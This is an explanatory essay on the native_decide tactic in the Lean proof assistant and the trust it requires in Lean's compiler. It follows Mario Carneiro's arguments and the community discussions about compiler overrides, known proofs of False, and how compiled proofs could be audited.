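# Mario Carneiro on native_decide and trust in Lean's compiler

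## How Lean checks a proof, and what native_decide changes

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical statements and proofs written in a formal language. It is also a programming language with its own compiler. A small program called the kernel checks most proofs, and the result does not depend on the compiler. The tactic `native_decide` instead proves a statement by compiling a test for it, running the test and accepting the answer, so trusting the proof requires trusting the compiler.

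Mario Carneiro, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, studies why anyone should believe a proof checker. *Type theory of Lean* (2019) announced his master's thesis on the logic behind Lean, and *Metamath Zero* (2019) described a small verifier that he intends to prove correct down to its machine code. He also wrote lean4lean, a second checker for Lean proofs, written in Lean. By the time of *Lean4Lean* (2026), he had proved parts of it correct, and the work had exposed a soundness bug.

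In *Type theory of lean 4*, a discussion that Horatiu Cheval opened in 2022 on the Lean users' chat forum, Carneiro proposed banning compiled evaluation from most of mathlib, the community's main library of formalised mathematics. But in the same message he denied that the feature was a mistake.

### Proof terms, axioms and the kernel

Lean users rarely write out a proof in full. They usually give tactics, commands such as `simp` (simplify) or `omega` (settle a statement of linear arithmetic), and let Lean fill in the steps. Each tactic is a program that may have bugs. Those bugs do not threaten soundness, the property that no false statement can be proved, because the kernel checks the result. According to The Lean Language Reference, every tactic must produce a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language that spells out the argument. If a faulty tactic builds an invalid term, the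 kernel rejects it, and the user gets an error instead of a theorem.

In the core language, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type of natural numbers. Checking a proof is therefore type checking. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the proposition the user stated. To compare them, it can unfold definitions and carry out computations, which logicians call reduction. For example, it treats `2 + 2` and `4` as the same because the first reduces to the second. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, a name it borrows from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. Under this criterion, a reader can ignore how a program found a proof and rely only on a small checker of the result.

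A proof may also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three.

- `propext`, propositional extensionality: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a user forms a quotient of a type by a relation, related elements become equal. If the relation is "same remainder on division by 7", then 3 and 10 become one element.
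- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has an element, one may take an element. Together with the other two it yields the law of the excluded middle.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If a proof is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`, a placeholder axiom that proves anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts the report as clean if it lists only the three standard axioms.

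The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid. Carneiro remarks in *Metamath Zero* that "trusted" is possibly the wrong word, since nobody may trust the code or have reason to. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces his list of what every Lean proof relies on, which includes the soundness of the logic, the checking of the proof, and the underlying hardware and operating system. A separate list covers people who run compiled Lean programs, and a proof that uses `native_decide` relies on everything in that list too. It adds the Lean compiler, which translates Lean into C, as well as the C compiler and every compiler override. An override is an annotation that makes the compiled program run something other than the definition the kernel checks.

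No checker can verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. In a discussion opened by Jakub Nowak (2025), Henrik Böving, the main developer of the tactic `bv_decide`, pointed out that Lean's elaborator, which translates what a user types into the core language, could mistranslate a statement. The kernel would then correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. Using `native_decide` does not change this risk.

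### One statement, three tactics

Lean's library has a decision procedure for statements like `2 + 2 ≠ 5`, a function that returns either "true" with a proof or "false" with a refutation. The expression `decide p` is the procedure's yes-or-no answer about a statement `p`, and the library lemma `of_decide_eq_true` converts a proof that the answer is `true` into a proof of `p`.

The tactic `decide` therefore only has to show that `decide (2 + 2 ≠ 5)` equals `true`. It builds a short proof term, consisting of the lemma and the claim that the two sides of this equation are the same. The kernel checks this claim by reducing the left side, which means running the procedure. 2 + 2 becomes 4, and 4 is not 5, so the result is `true`, which matches the right side. The elaborator has already done the same reduction to see whether the tactic would succeed, but only the kernel's run matters for trust,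 since a mistake in the elaborator's run would lead to a term that the kernel rejects.

With `decide +kernel`, the elaborator skips its own evaluation and sends the same term straight to the kernel. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, explained in *About native_decide*, a thread begun by Alfredo Moreira-Rosa (2025), that the `+kernel` form is nearly always faster when it succeeds, while plain `decide` may fail sooner because it unfolds fewer definitions. Both forms rely on the same trusted code, though the name `+kernel` can suggest a weaker guarantee. External checkers such as lean4lean and nanoda are separate programs that recheck Lean proofs, and they can repeat the computation in both cases.

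`native_decide`, which users can also write as `decide +native`, takes another route. Miller set out its original design in *Linter for native_decide*, a thread begun by Michael Rothgang (2025):

1. The tactic adds an auxiliary definition, here `auxdef`, a Boolean whose value is `decide (2 + 2 ≠ 5)`.
2. It adds an auxiliary lemma that states `2 + 2 ≠ 5`, with the proof term `of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool auxdef true rfl)`.
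3. The kernel checks this lemma, and if it passes, the tactic closes the user's goal with it.

The second step's term uses `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom about two Booleans a and b: if `Lean.reduceBool a = b`, then `a = b`. For the final `rfl` to type-check, `Lean.reduceBool auxdef` and `true` must be the same. The kernel checks this with a special rule for `reduceBool`, which calls Lean's evaluator for compiled definitions and takes the result, `true` or `false`, as the value. With `decide`, the kernel would unfold `auxdef` instead. The kernel still type-checks the lemma, but it doesn't check the steps of the computation.

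The axiom is mathematically trivial. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual written for this design, explains that it exists to mark proofs that depend on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. The evaluation rule is the dangerous part. If the compiled program returns `true` where the definition itself gives `false`, the kernel accepts an equation between the two, and anything can then be proved. In the Cheval discussion, Carneiro first said that the rule made it "kind of hopeless" to prove Lean consistent. A minute later he corrected himself, saying that a proof could still go through if one assumed that every compiled evaluation agrees with the logic. That assumption is about a large program, and nothing in his thesis helps to justify it.

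Using `native_decide` to prove `2 + 2 ≠ 5` has no benefit. It adds the compiler, the runtime and the overrides to the trusted computing base just to avoid computing a sum in the kernel. Since Lean 4.29, the tactic itself runs the program and asserts the result as a separate axiom, a change Joachim Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up*, but the same code still has to be correct.

### Why people want compiled evaluation

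The kernel computes slowly. Carneiro called its algorithm "not really optimized at all" in *Trusting native_decide*, a thread begun by Niels Voss (2025). Moreira-Rosa used `native_decide` as a stopgap while developing an automated proof and found the finished version without it about ten times slower. That is one user's project, and a tenfold slowdown is often bearable, but some other computations do not finish in the kernel at all.

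Recursion is a common reason for `decide` to fail. In *Proofs by computation*, Shubakur Mitra (2025) gave the example of a function `fstdig` that finds the first digit of a number n. It returns n if n is below 10, and otherwise calls itself on n divided by 10, rounded down. Lean needs a proof that such a function stops, in this case because its argument keeps getting smaller, and stores that proof inside the definition. This is called well-founded recursion. Structural recursion, in which a function only removes one layer of its input at each call, needs no such proof. When the kernel evaluates a well-founded definition, it may also have to reduce the termination proof, and it can get stuck doing so. `decide` fails on `fstdig 7654321 = 7` even though the calculation takes only six divisions. The compiler discards proofs before it generates code, so the compiled function does the divisions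 without evaluating the termination proof.

The standard axioms cause a similar problem. An axiom has no definition to unfold, so a computation that passes through one may stop before it finishes. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* shows the number 0 wrapped in a conversion that `propext` justifies. The kernel's reduction rules cannot remove the wrapping, but compiled code evaluates the term to 0.

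Mitra wanted a tactic between `decide` and `native_decide` that would follow the compiled program's steps and write a proof as it went. He built a small version for `fstdig` out of `simp`. It was faster than `decide` and slower than `native_decide`, and it needed hand-written declarations for the functions involved. So when a kernel computation is slow, users can sometimes avoid trusting the compiler, but doing so can take real work.

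The kernel handles large natural numbers quickly, but only because it treats them as a special case. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, so a million is written in unary, as a million nested successors. The kernel bypasses this definition and hands basic operations to GMP, a widely used library for big-number arithmetic. When asked in the Voss thread what would happen with a user's own copy of the type, Carneiro replied that it would be extremely slow, because the kernel would work on it in unary.

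The kernel thus already relies on some fast outside code, and Carneiro counted two soundness bugs that came in with the growing list of built-in operations. An earlier version of *Lean4Lean* (2024) contrasts this with Lean 3, whose kernel had no reported soundness bugs in its entire release history. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued in the Cheval discussion that trusting the compiler is different from trusting GMP, which is heavily tested, has a clear specification, and could be replaced by another library that does the same job. The compiler was new, far more complex, and had no alternative implementation. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. De Moura also explained that he had added `reduceBool` for users who do not mind a large trusted computing base, as in software verification, where many tools already rely on complicated solvers, but the intended user never used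 it.

Software verification later produced the strongest case for native evaluation, the tactic `bv_decide`. It proves statements about bitvectors, the fixed-width binary numbers that processors work with. An example is the identity x + y = (x xor y) + 2(x and y) for all 32-bit x and y, which has 2^64 pairs, too many to try one by one. According to Lean's documentation, the tactic instead assumes that the goal is false and translates this assumption into a Boolean circuit, a step known as bit-blasting, and then into a long logical formula. It gives the formula to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample to the goal. If there are none, it writes a certificate in the LRAT format, which lists deductions that end in a contradiction.

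Lean then checks the certificate with a checker that is proved, in Lean, to answer `true` only when the formula has no solution. `bv_decide` runs this checker as compiled code to establish that it answers `true` on this certificate. A bug in the SAT solver can therefore only make the tactic fail. Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*, describe the result as a proof "trusting only the Lean compiler and kernel". They used it to verify more than 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM, a compiler framework used by many programming languages.

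In *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025), Carneiro suspected that `bv_decide` used the compiler more than it had to, since the kernel could check small certificates itself. Böving replied that the compiled run does more than check the certificate. It also repeats the bit-blasting to show that the formula matches the original goal, and this uses hash tables with up to hundreds of thousands of entries. He guessed that a kernel-only mode would help about 0.1 per cent of users. Carneiro answered that mathlib had no uses of the tactic from which to calculate a percentage. Both can be right, because Böving's users are mostly outside mathlib, in research and industry.

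*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) compares two ways to turn a certificate into a theorem. Carneiro's mathlib command `lrat_proof` replays the certificate in the kernel, one proof step per deduction. This doesn't require trusting the compiler, but the proof term grows with the certificate, so the command runs out of memory on large ones. The other way is reflection, which `bv_decide` uses. A compiled checker takes the certificate as input data, and the proof term only applies the checker's correctness theorem to the result. Szeider used reflection to import 174 terabytes of certificates for the empty-hexagon problem, a question about points in the plane, directly from the solver as it ran. *PBLean* (2026), a tool for a related kind of certificate, supports both methods and keeps explicit proof terms as the fallback for people who won't trust the compiler.

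## Carneiro's objection that the trusted code has no fixed limit

De Moura's main worry about native evaluation was that Lean's compiler is large and has bugs. Carneiro worries more that other people can extend the compiler, so that nobody can say in advance which code a native proof will rely on. His argument has three premises:

1. A native proof is only as good as the answer that the compiled program gives.
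2. Compiler overrides can make that program compute something other than the definition the kernel sees.
3. Any library or user can add overrides.

In May 2025 Carneiro concluded that people who accept such proofs are trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Each proof runs a finite amount of code, but that code depends on which libraries the proof imports and what those libraries add, so reviewing the compiler once does not cover later proofs.

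The first premise follows from how `native_decide` works, and nobody in these discussions disputed it. The other two depend on what overrides can do.

### Three ways to change what the compiler runs

Lean has three kinds of override. In each case the kernel goes on using the original definition, here called `f`.

- `implemented_by`: the author of `f` names another Lean function `g`, and compiled programs call `g` wherever the source code calls `f`. Lean does not check that the two give the same results.
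- `extern`: the author names a function written in C, and compiled programs use that instead, as The Lean Language Reference's *Foreign Function Interface* explains. Lean's logic does not cover C code, so Lean cannot compare the two.
- `csimp`: someone proves a theorem of the form `f = g`, and programs compiled after the theorem use `g` in place of `f`.

Programmers use overrides mostly for speed. Lean's documentation gives the example of an equality test for arrays, where the replacement first checks whether both arrays are the same object in memory and compares their contents only if they are not. The same page warns that a wrong `implemented_by` makes it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`. The proposition `False` has no proof in a sound system, and every other statement follows from it.

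`csimp` is safer, because the author has to prove that the replacement is right. It can still go wrong if the proof rests on a bad axiom, according to *Attributes*, a list of Lean's annotations with their official descriptions. Eric Wieser, a mathlib maintainer, gave an example in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (2025). He defined `one` as 1 and `bad_one` as 2, added an axiom that asserts `False`, and used it to prove `one = bad_one`. After he tagged this theorem with `csimp`, `native_decide` proved `one = 2`, and the axiom report listed `ofReduceBool` but not the false axiom. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested that `csimp` could reject theorems that depend on nonstandard axioms. Wieser preferred a warning, since people often leave such a proof unfinished while they work on something else.

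### A zero that runs as six

In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) gave a short example of a false override. He defined `six` as 6 and `zero` as 0, then marked `zero` with `implemented_by six`. As a result, `zero` is 0 in the kernel but 6 in a compiled program.

This makes the logic inconsistent. If a user uses `native_decide` to prove `zero = 6`, the compiled program compares 6 with 6 and returns `true`, so Lean accepts the statement. The kernel can also prove `zero = 0` by unfolding the definition. Together these give `0 = 6`, from which `False` follows.

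Carneiro used the example to show that memory safety breaks too. In a memory-safe language, ordinary code cannot read or write memory outside the objects it is using. Lean has a function for reading an array that takes a position and a proof that the position is inside the array. Carneiro used it to read position `zero` of an array of three entries, with a proof that 0 is less than 3. The compiled program instead reads position 6, which is outside the array. This happens even without `native_decide`. Carneiro had first said that `implemented_by` was dangerous only in combination with native evaluation, but he corrected himself when Mac Malone, who works on Lean's build tool, questioned the claim.

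An unsound logic can also break memory safety. If `native_decide` can prove `False`, a programmer can use that proof to "prove" that 6 is less than 3, and then read outside an array in code that has no override of its own. Carneiro therefore saw soundness and memory safety as linked, and thought Lean should be able to offer both.

He concluded that for anyone who uses native evaluation, "every implemented_by is effectively an axiom". Someone who writes a false one is at fault in the same way as someone who adds a false axiom. Yaël Dillies, a mathlib contributor, made a similar point in the 2025 thread *Automated verification of native_decide*. Dillies called native_decide an axiom scheme, meaning that anyone who uses it accepts a separate assumption for each replaced function that the program calls.

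Even the list of three overrides may be incomplete. Malone pointed out that a metaprogram (Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file) can overwrite the compiled form of a definition without an annotation. Carneiro replied that somebody still has to write the metaprogram, and that reviewers can see it and object. He compared Lean with Rust, a programming language in which authors mark risky code with the word `unsafe`. The marks do not prevent mistakes, but they let a reviewer read a few places instead of a whole library. Malone answered that Lean's compiler, unlike Rust's, does not require such a mark.

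Carneiro said he was trying to reduce accidents among fallible colleagues, not to stop malicious users. His reply seems good enough for that purpose, at least for an ordinary library. If the author is hostile, Malone's point makes the third premise stronger than Carneiro had made it.

### Input and output

Some of Lean's built-in overrides for input and output already conflict with the logic, so users can get a false result without adding anything.

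In Lean's logic, a function always gives the same output for the same input, but reading a clock gives different answers at different times. Lean fits such operations into the logic by treating them as functions of the state of the world. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Logical Model*, each operation takes a token that stands for the current state and returns another token when it finishes. Lean uses a token because no computer can store the state of the entire world.

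In the logic, a token is a value like any other, so a program can keep an old one and reuse it to return to an earlier state. The running program ignores the token and continues from the current state. Voss (2024), in *Semantics of IO don't match provable properties?*, wrote a program that prints "hello" and then reuses the original token to print "ok". When he ran it, both lines appeared, but he could prove in Lean that the program was equal to one that prints only "ok", because in the model the original token represents the state before "hello" was printed.

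Voss's example did not prove `False`. In May 2025 another one did. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, asked for proofs of `False` that needed no new axiom and no new `implemented_by`, and Robin Arnez found one. It uses Lean's heartbeat counter, which measures how much work Lean has done so that it can stop computations that run too long. Wieser's shorter version goes as follows:

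1. He defines a function that takes a number, stores it in memory and returns the current reading of the counter. Every call starts from the same world token.
2. He claims that the function gives different results for 0 and for 0 + 1 − 1. `native_decide` runs the function twice. The counter has moved on between the two calls, so the results differ, and Lean accepts the claim.
3. The tactic `simp` simplifies 0 + 1 − 1 to 0. The claim is now that the function's result for 0 differs from itself, which is `False`.

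Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, found this the most interesting example so far because it fits into a single proof that uses only the usual tactics. It also shows that the software of the time did not match the manual. According to the manual, a program cannot extract an ordinary number from an input-output operation without a clearly marked unsafe operator. The function here did so without one, because the type of tokens had only one element, which anybody could write down.

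In July, Rute thought a new build of Lean had fixed the problem. Arnez explained that the compiler had only become better at inlining, which means replacing a function call with the function's body. Rute then added an unused parameter to prevent inlining, and the proof of `False` worked again. By then Cameron Zwarich, who was working on the compiler, had a fix in progress.

In the 2025 Voss thread, Carneiro argued that hiding what tokens are made of would not be enough, because a program could still save a token it received and reuse it. He thought Lean would have to hide the fact that input-output operations are functions. Lean's textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* gives a newer definition of these operations, in which they are still functions that take a token.

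He also suspected a deeper problem with reference cells, which are pieces of memory that a program can write to and read back. If a cell can hold any value of some type A, then writing two different values must be two different operations, since reading the cell afterwards gives different answers. So there are at least as many operations as values in A. But A could be the type of all properties of operations, and by Cantor's theorem there are more properties of operations than operations. Carneiro sketched this contradiction in Lean by assuming axioms about cells. He admitted that it was "a bit handwavy" and that he had no proof of `False`.

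### "Unsound by design"

Voss asked Carneiro how confident he was that the overrides in core Lean are consistent, and Carneiro answered that they are "definitely not". He called the compiler "unsound by design", but he meant this less harshly than it sounds, since he immediately compared it with Lean's list of axioms, which is also inconsistent by design because it includes `sorryAx`.

People don't think `sorry` ruins Lean, because the axiom report shows which theorems depend on it. Carneiro wanted Lean to track overrides in the same way, so that users could see which dangerous ones a proof had used. He also uses the term "soundness bug" only for a proof of `False` that the kernel accepts with no axioms beyond the standard three. By that definition, neither the heartbeat proof nor `zero = 6` is a soundness bug.

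The comparison with `sorry` also helps with the question of whether one can prove Lean consistent. A consistency proof like the one in Carneiro's thesis builds a mathematical model in which each expression stands for an object, then shows that any two expressions the kernel treats as equal stand for the same object. Under the `ofReduceBool` design, the kernel also treated an expression as equal to whatever the compiled program returned, so the proof needs Carneiro's extra assumption that all compiled results agree with the model. In the 2022 Cheval thread, he conceded that this was not "as self-contained of a claim as one would like".

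The heartbeat proof shows that the assumption was false for Lean as it stood in 2025, so a consistency theorem that relies on it would establish nothing about that version. In the same 2022 thread, Gabriel Ebner, a Lean developer, had suggested the better approach of leaving native evaluation out of the theory and treating it like `sorry`. The theorem would then cover every proof that does not use native evaluation, but no others. The design that Breitner announced in 2026 suits this approach because each compiled result now enters a proof as its own axiom.

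### Attempts to close the set

Böving disputed the third premise for his own tactic, `bv_decide`. He argued in May 2025 that it runs only code from core Lean, so only the overrides in core can affect it, and people can review those. In the Moreira-Rosa thread that September, he argued more generally that native evaluation can be fine if a tactic's author controls all the code that runs and an attacker controls only the input.

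A closed set of overrides may still be inconsistent, and the heartbeat proof used nothing from outside core. But that proof needed input-output operations, whereas the program that `bv_decide` runs works with hash tables, arrays and strings, according to Böving. I therefore see no reason to think the known inconsistency affects it.

Carneiro answered that someone who reads the finished proof cannot easily tell that `bv_decide` produced it, because at the time every native proof cited the same axiom. To rely on Böving's argument, the reader would have to trust that nobody had interfered with Lean while the tactic was running. Carneiro did not say that `bv_decide` was wrong, but he suggested giving it a separate axiom. When Böving objected that everyone else could use that axiom too, Carneiro agreed that it would not help against an adversary. Böving's argument therefore works for people who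 run the tactic themselves on code they know, but it is much weaker for someone who receives a proof from a stranger.

In *idea* (2025), Alex Meiburg, who had written a Lean library for computing with real numbers, proposed a limit for all native proofs. He believed that mathematicians rejected `native_decide` because of `implemented_by`, not because of the amount of code they would have to trust. He wanted an option that would inspect the compiled program and stop with an error if it used any `implemented_by` or `extern`, but would still allow `csimp`.

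Wieser replied that without overrides one could not even add natural numbers. Meiburg checked and found that arithmetic uses `extern`, so he considered allowing `extern` and forbidding only `implemented_by`. He had found only a handful of functions with `implemented_by` that seemed likely to come up in a theorem. But Wieser pointed out that a user can get the same effect as `implemented_by` by exporting a Lean function under a C name and pointing an `extern` at that name. Meiburg conceded the point and said he wanted some way to trust the compiler and core "but not any of my own code".

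Carneiro thought Meiburg really needed a record of which overrides a native proof had used, and a list of approved ones, such as those for natural numbers. Three months later he said a remedy could be as simple as banning or approving each `implemented_by` and `extern`, and tracking the axioms behind each `csimp` theorem. This would answer his objection by giving the trusted code a limit. But the approved list could not include everything in core, because core contains the input-output functions.

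It is unclear how much harm bad overrides do in practice. Rute thought they were the most likely source of trouble in real use, but that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Carneiro had likewise said in 2023 that such inconsistencies were much more frequent than true soundness bugs.

### The compiler without its extensions

In February 2022, de Moura welcomed the idea of tracking overrides but said that users would still be trusting the compiler, which had many bugs that someone could exploit to prove `False`.

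Carneiro replied that most people do not worry about compiler bugs, and that defending against them is "on the paranoid end of the spectrum". Without extension points, he said, the compiler is "at least a bounded thing that you can audit". One could check it once, regardless of the program it was compiling. With `implemented_by`, that audit would not be enough, because any user could add something as powerful as an axiom.

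De Moura accepted the remark about paranoia only for heavily used compilers such as GCC and Clang, and noted that even those have obscure bugs that an adversary can exploit. "Who is going to do the audit?" he asked. It would include the runtime, which contains low-level C code. He said the same reasoning would let people audit and then trust SMT solvers, the complex automatic provers common in software verification, and he expected that to produce many proofs of `False`. He feared that someone would announce a major result in Lean that turned out to depend on a compiler bug.

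I think Carneiro was right about what would make an audit possible, and de Moura was also right that nobody was going to carry it out.

An exchange in Meiburg (2025), in *Discussion*, shows the kind of problem an auditor would have to consider. Lean compiles to C, and Carneiro noted that an infinite loop is undefined behaviour in C, so a C compiler may translate one in any way. Suppose a Lean function searches for a number with some property and can only return "found". If no such number exists, the search should run forever. A C compiler might instead shorten the function to one that returns "found" at once, and `native_decide` would accept the answer. Meiburg tried to prove `False` along these lines, but `native_decide` hung. Carneiro compiled a smaller function of this type with GCC, which kept the infinite loop, although he believed that it was allowed to remove it. The attack therefore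 failed only because of how GCC handles such loops, which its developers are free to change.

When GasStationManager asked in May 2025 whether one could verify a part of the language without input and output, Carneiro said that he knew of no obvious counterexamples beyond those already mentioned, but that this was very different from having a strategy for doing it. Voss had guessed that verifying the whole compiler might take tens of millions of dollars of labour. Böving said in December 2025 that Lean's developers did not want to attempt it, because they would have to repair the proofs every time they changed the compiler. He thought it more realistic to build a separate, trustworthy engine for native computation. De Moura had suggested something similar in 2022 when he proposed a much simpler compiler just for proofs, small enough to verify.

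## Whether a compiled proof can be audited

Even someone who trusts Lean's compiler needs to know which overrides a native proof used. Carneiro's second complaint is that Lean does not keep the information needed to find out. He ran into a simpler form of the problem in October 2023, when he proved `False` and the axiom report listed no axioms.

### A proof of False with no axioms

Carneiro was writing lean4lean at the time, so he had to work out what the kernel did with `reduceBool`, the function that triggers compiled evaluation. He wrote a program, `foo`, that reads one random byte (a number from 0 to 255) and returns `true` if it is at least 128. He then stated two contradictory lemmas, that `reduceBool foo` equals `false` and that it equals `true`. The kernel ran the program afresh for each lemma, so Lean accepted both if the first run returned `false` and the second returned `true`.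 The chance of this was 1/4, since each run was equally likely to return either value. Otherwise Lean rejected at least one lemma, and he could try again.

The axiom report was empty because the proof never used `ofReduceBool`, the axiom `native_decide` needs to get from a fact about `reduceBool foo` to a fact about `foo`. Carneiro's two lemmas were both about `reduceBool foo` and contradicted each other directly, so the proof didn't need the axiom. The kernel accepted the lemmas because of its evaluation rule, which doesn't appear in the report because the report lists only axioms. By Carneiro's definition this was a soundness bug, unlike the later heartbeat proof.

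He suggested turning `reduceBool` itself into an axiom. Morrison objected that Lean had to be able to compute with it, and instead added an axiom, `trustCompiler`, for `reduceBool` to depend on. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, quotes the resulting definition. One step in it does nothing except mention `trustCompiler`, which is enough for the axiom report to list that axiom.

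In Morrison's first version, the axiom `trustCompiler` asserted `False`. Tomas Skrivan, another Lean user, pointed out that `True` would work just as well. A few hours later Carneiro said that "the robots" had discovered how effective the axiom was, presumably because an automated search could prove anything with it. Morrison changed the axiom to `True`, and the fix went into a release candidate of Lean 4.2.

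An axiom that asserts `True` adds nothing to the logic and serves only as a label. Robin Arnez showed in the Hanson thread that `ofReduceBool` was redundant too. The kernel's rule gives `true` for a program that returns `true` and `false` for one that returns `false`. Since these are the only Booleans, `reduceBool` must return its input unchanged, which is all that `ofReduceBool` asserts.

Carneiro and Morrison also disagreed about lean4checker, a tool that replays stored proofs through Lean's kernel. It rejected the random-byte proof, and Morrison added the example to its tests. Because the example was random, the tests built successfully only a quarter of the time. Carneiro proposed replacing it with a predictable program. If a certain file is missing, the program creates it and returns `true`. Otherwise, it deletes the file and returns `false`.

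Carneiro was surprised that lean4checker had rejected the proof of `False`. Timo Carlin-Burns found that it also rejected a harmless proof about a program that always returns `true`. The tool loaded definitions without their compiled code, so the kernel had nothing to run. Morrison was content with this, since the aim was to reject the example. Carneiro thought that lean4checker should accept the proof and that the proof should depend on `trustCompiler`. He thought rejecting it made sense only for someone who wanted `reduceBool` removed from the kernel.

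Morrison's answer is good enough for a project that bans native evaluation, but it does not help a project that uses native proofs, because a checker that rejects all of them cannot distinguish the valid ones from the invalid ones.

### A tampered proof that looks ordinary

The 2023 fix made native proofs visible, but they all looked the same in the axiom report. In May 2025 Carneiro called this "pretty much useless from a trust perspective", except for checking that native evaluation was absent.

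Shreyas Srinivas had a practical version of this complaint. He had kept `native_decide` out of the Equational Theories project, a large collaboration in algebra, because proofs that used it failed lean4checker. He compared `bv_decide` with Veil, a verification tool that by default inserts theorems with `sorry` after an external solver has approved them. In a big project, it takes extra work to tell those `sorry`s from the gaps people mean to fill. Böving thought the comparison unfair, since Veil trusts the solver's answer and `bv_decide` checks it. Carneiro replied that this was beside the point because, even if `bv_decide` is a good use of native evaluation, it is "still blending into the crowd".

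He then showed that the problem is worse if somebody is cheating. His demonstration works as follows:

1. He defines a constant as `false` and adds a `csimp` rule that makes compiled programs use `true` in its place. The rule's proof is circular, which Lean allows in code marked `unsafe`. The rule is also local, so it lapses at the end of that part of the file.
2. While the rule is in force, he defines a program that returns the constant. The compiled program returns `true`, although the definition gives `false`, and native evaluation turns the mismatch into a proof of `False`.
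3. He redefines the tactic `bv_decide` so that it cites this proof.

Further down the file, a theorem that states `False` now seems to have an ordinary proof by `bv_decide`. Its axiom report lists `ofReduceBool`, as it would for a legitimate proof. The program depends on no axioms, both definitions print exactly as written, and Lean finds no `csimp` annotation on either. None of these checks shows why the compiled code returns `true`.

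Böving suggested that the axiom report could print the expression Lean had evaluated. Carneiro answered that he had designed the example "to foil every post hoc rationalization method available", including that one. The report would print the honest definition, with no sign of the rule.

Carneiro slightly overstates his case. In an example this small, anyone who reads the definition can see that the program should return `false`. But this check requires evaluating the definition independently, and people use native evaluation mostly when the kernel cannot do that. A reader of the source file could also find the rule, so the demonstration matters most for someone who receives only the finished proof.

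### What Lean does not record

The tampering leaves no trace because of how Lean processes a definition. In the Voss thread, Carneiro explained that Lean first turns the user's text into an intermediate form, the pre-definition. From this it separately produces the term for the kernel and the code for the computer, but it does not store the pre-definition itself. The `.olean` file, in which Lean saves a processed module, contains the compiled result but no record of how the compiler produced it.

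A program can list the axioms behind an ordinary proof by following the names of the theorems and axioms in the proof term. But when a proof uses code compiled with a `csimp` rule, that code contains no reference to the theorem behind the rule, or to any false axiom that theorem depends on. Carneiro concluded in the Meiburg thread that nobody could write an outside tool to list the overrides and axioms behind a native proof, because the files don't contain that information.

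This is also one of the reasons lean4lean does not support native evaluation. Carneiro gave a different reason when he announced the checker in October 2023. Lean4lean is written entirely in Lean, and to run compiled programs it would need an interpreter written in Lean as well. The existing interpreter is in C++, and he doubted that a Lean version could be fast enough. He could have called the C++ one as a black box, but that would have undermined his hope of proving that everything lean4lean accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory.

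Breitner asked whether lean4lean could ignore the compiled code and evaluate the definition instead. Carneiro said it could, but evaluation would often get stuck on functions that only the compiler can run. Even when it didn't, it might need far too much time or memory.

By March 2025 Carneiro had found that Lean discards the record of which `csimp` theorems its compiler used. Without that record, lean4lean cannot justify a native proof, even with a full mathematical model of the compiled code, because it cannot show that the code agrees with the definition in the kernel. More work on lean4lean cannot fix this unless Lean starts to save more information.

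### Proposed repairs

Lean would have to track overrides during compilation to produce the record of them that Carneiro wanted. His model was `simp?`, a version of the `simp` tactic that reports which lemmas it used. Lean would save a similar list of `csimp` theorems with each compiled definition, and an extended axiom report could then trace each theorem back to its axioms. He had already said in 2023 that a report on a native proof should also show every `implemented_by`. Morrison thought the `csimp` part looked fixable but gave it low priority.

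The other half of Carneiro's remedy was a list of approved overrides. Several people proposed versions of it in the GasStationManager thread of December 2025. Skrivan's version would also exclude `partial` functions, which Lean does not require to terminate. Weiyi Wang was less sure about a list. Lean's developers had recently fixed a conflict between the compiler and one way of interpreting Lean's logic, and Wang asked how anyone would remember to look for the next one. A list would show reviewers which overrides to check, but they would still have to think of such conflicts themselves.

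Another approach is to reduce the need for native evaluation. In the Voss thread, Rute imagined a `super_norm_num`, a stronger relative of the mathlib tactic `norm_num`, which proves statements about numbers. It would start with the most common uses of `native_decide` and gradually cover more. Carneiro thought a tool limited to pure computation, without `implemented_by` or `extern`, would be very useful. Rute also suggested making the kernel faster and using lean4lean to prove each improvement correct. Voss objected that such measures would not make `native_decide` itself more trustworthy. Rute did not mind, because he saw the tactic as "more of a crutch than a desired tool".

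The size of the computation matters. Böving pointed out in December that certificates for `bv_decide` can run to hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. A proof that followed every step of the certificate check would be as hard for the kernel to check as the certificate itself. GasStationManager, who was looking for ways to replace `native_decide` in AI-written proofs, mostly saw small calculations, and Morrison hoped new automation would soon handle those with ordinary kernel proofs. One candidate is `cbv`, a tactic that evaluates expressions by unfolding and simplifying them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026) describes it as significantly expanded in that release.

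For large computations, either the compiler or the separate engine that Böving preferred has to be trustworthy. Lean's developers had been reluctant to verify the compiler because the proofs would need constant repair. To avoid this, Moreira-Rosa suggested using the compiler's correctness proof to generate a proof term for each computation, since later changes to the compiler would not affect those terms. Wang expected such terms to be huge, and Mirek Olšák noted that a large term would cancel the gain in speed.

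Carneiro did not expect Lean to offer full assurance for compiled programs. He said in the Voss thread that this requires something like CakeML, CompCert or his own Metamath Zero. CakeML is a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, and CompCert is one for C. Both have machine-checked proofs that the code they produce behaves as the source program should. "That's not in lean's future," he wrote, though people could still verify Lean programs if they assume the compiler works.

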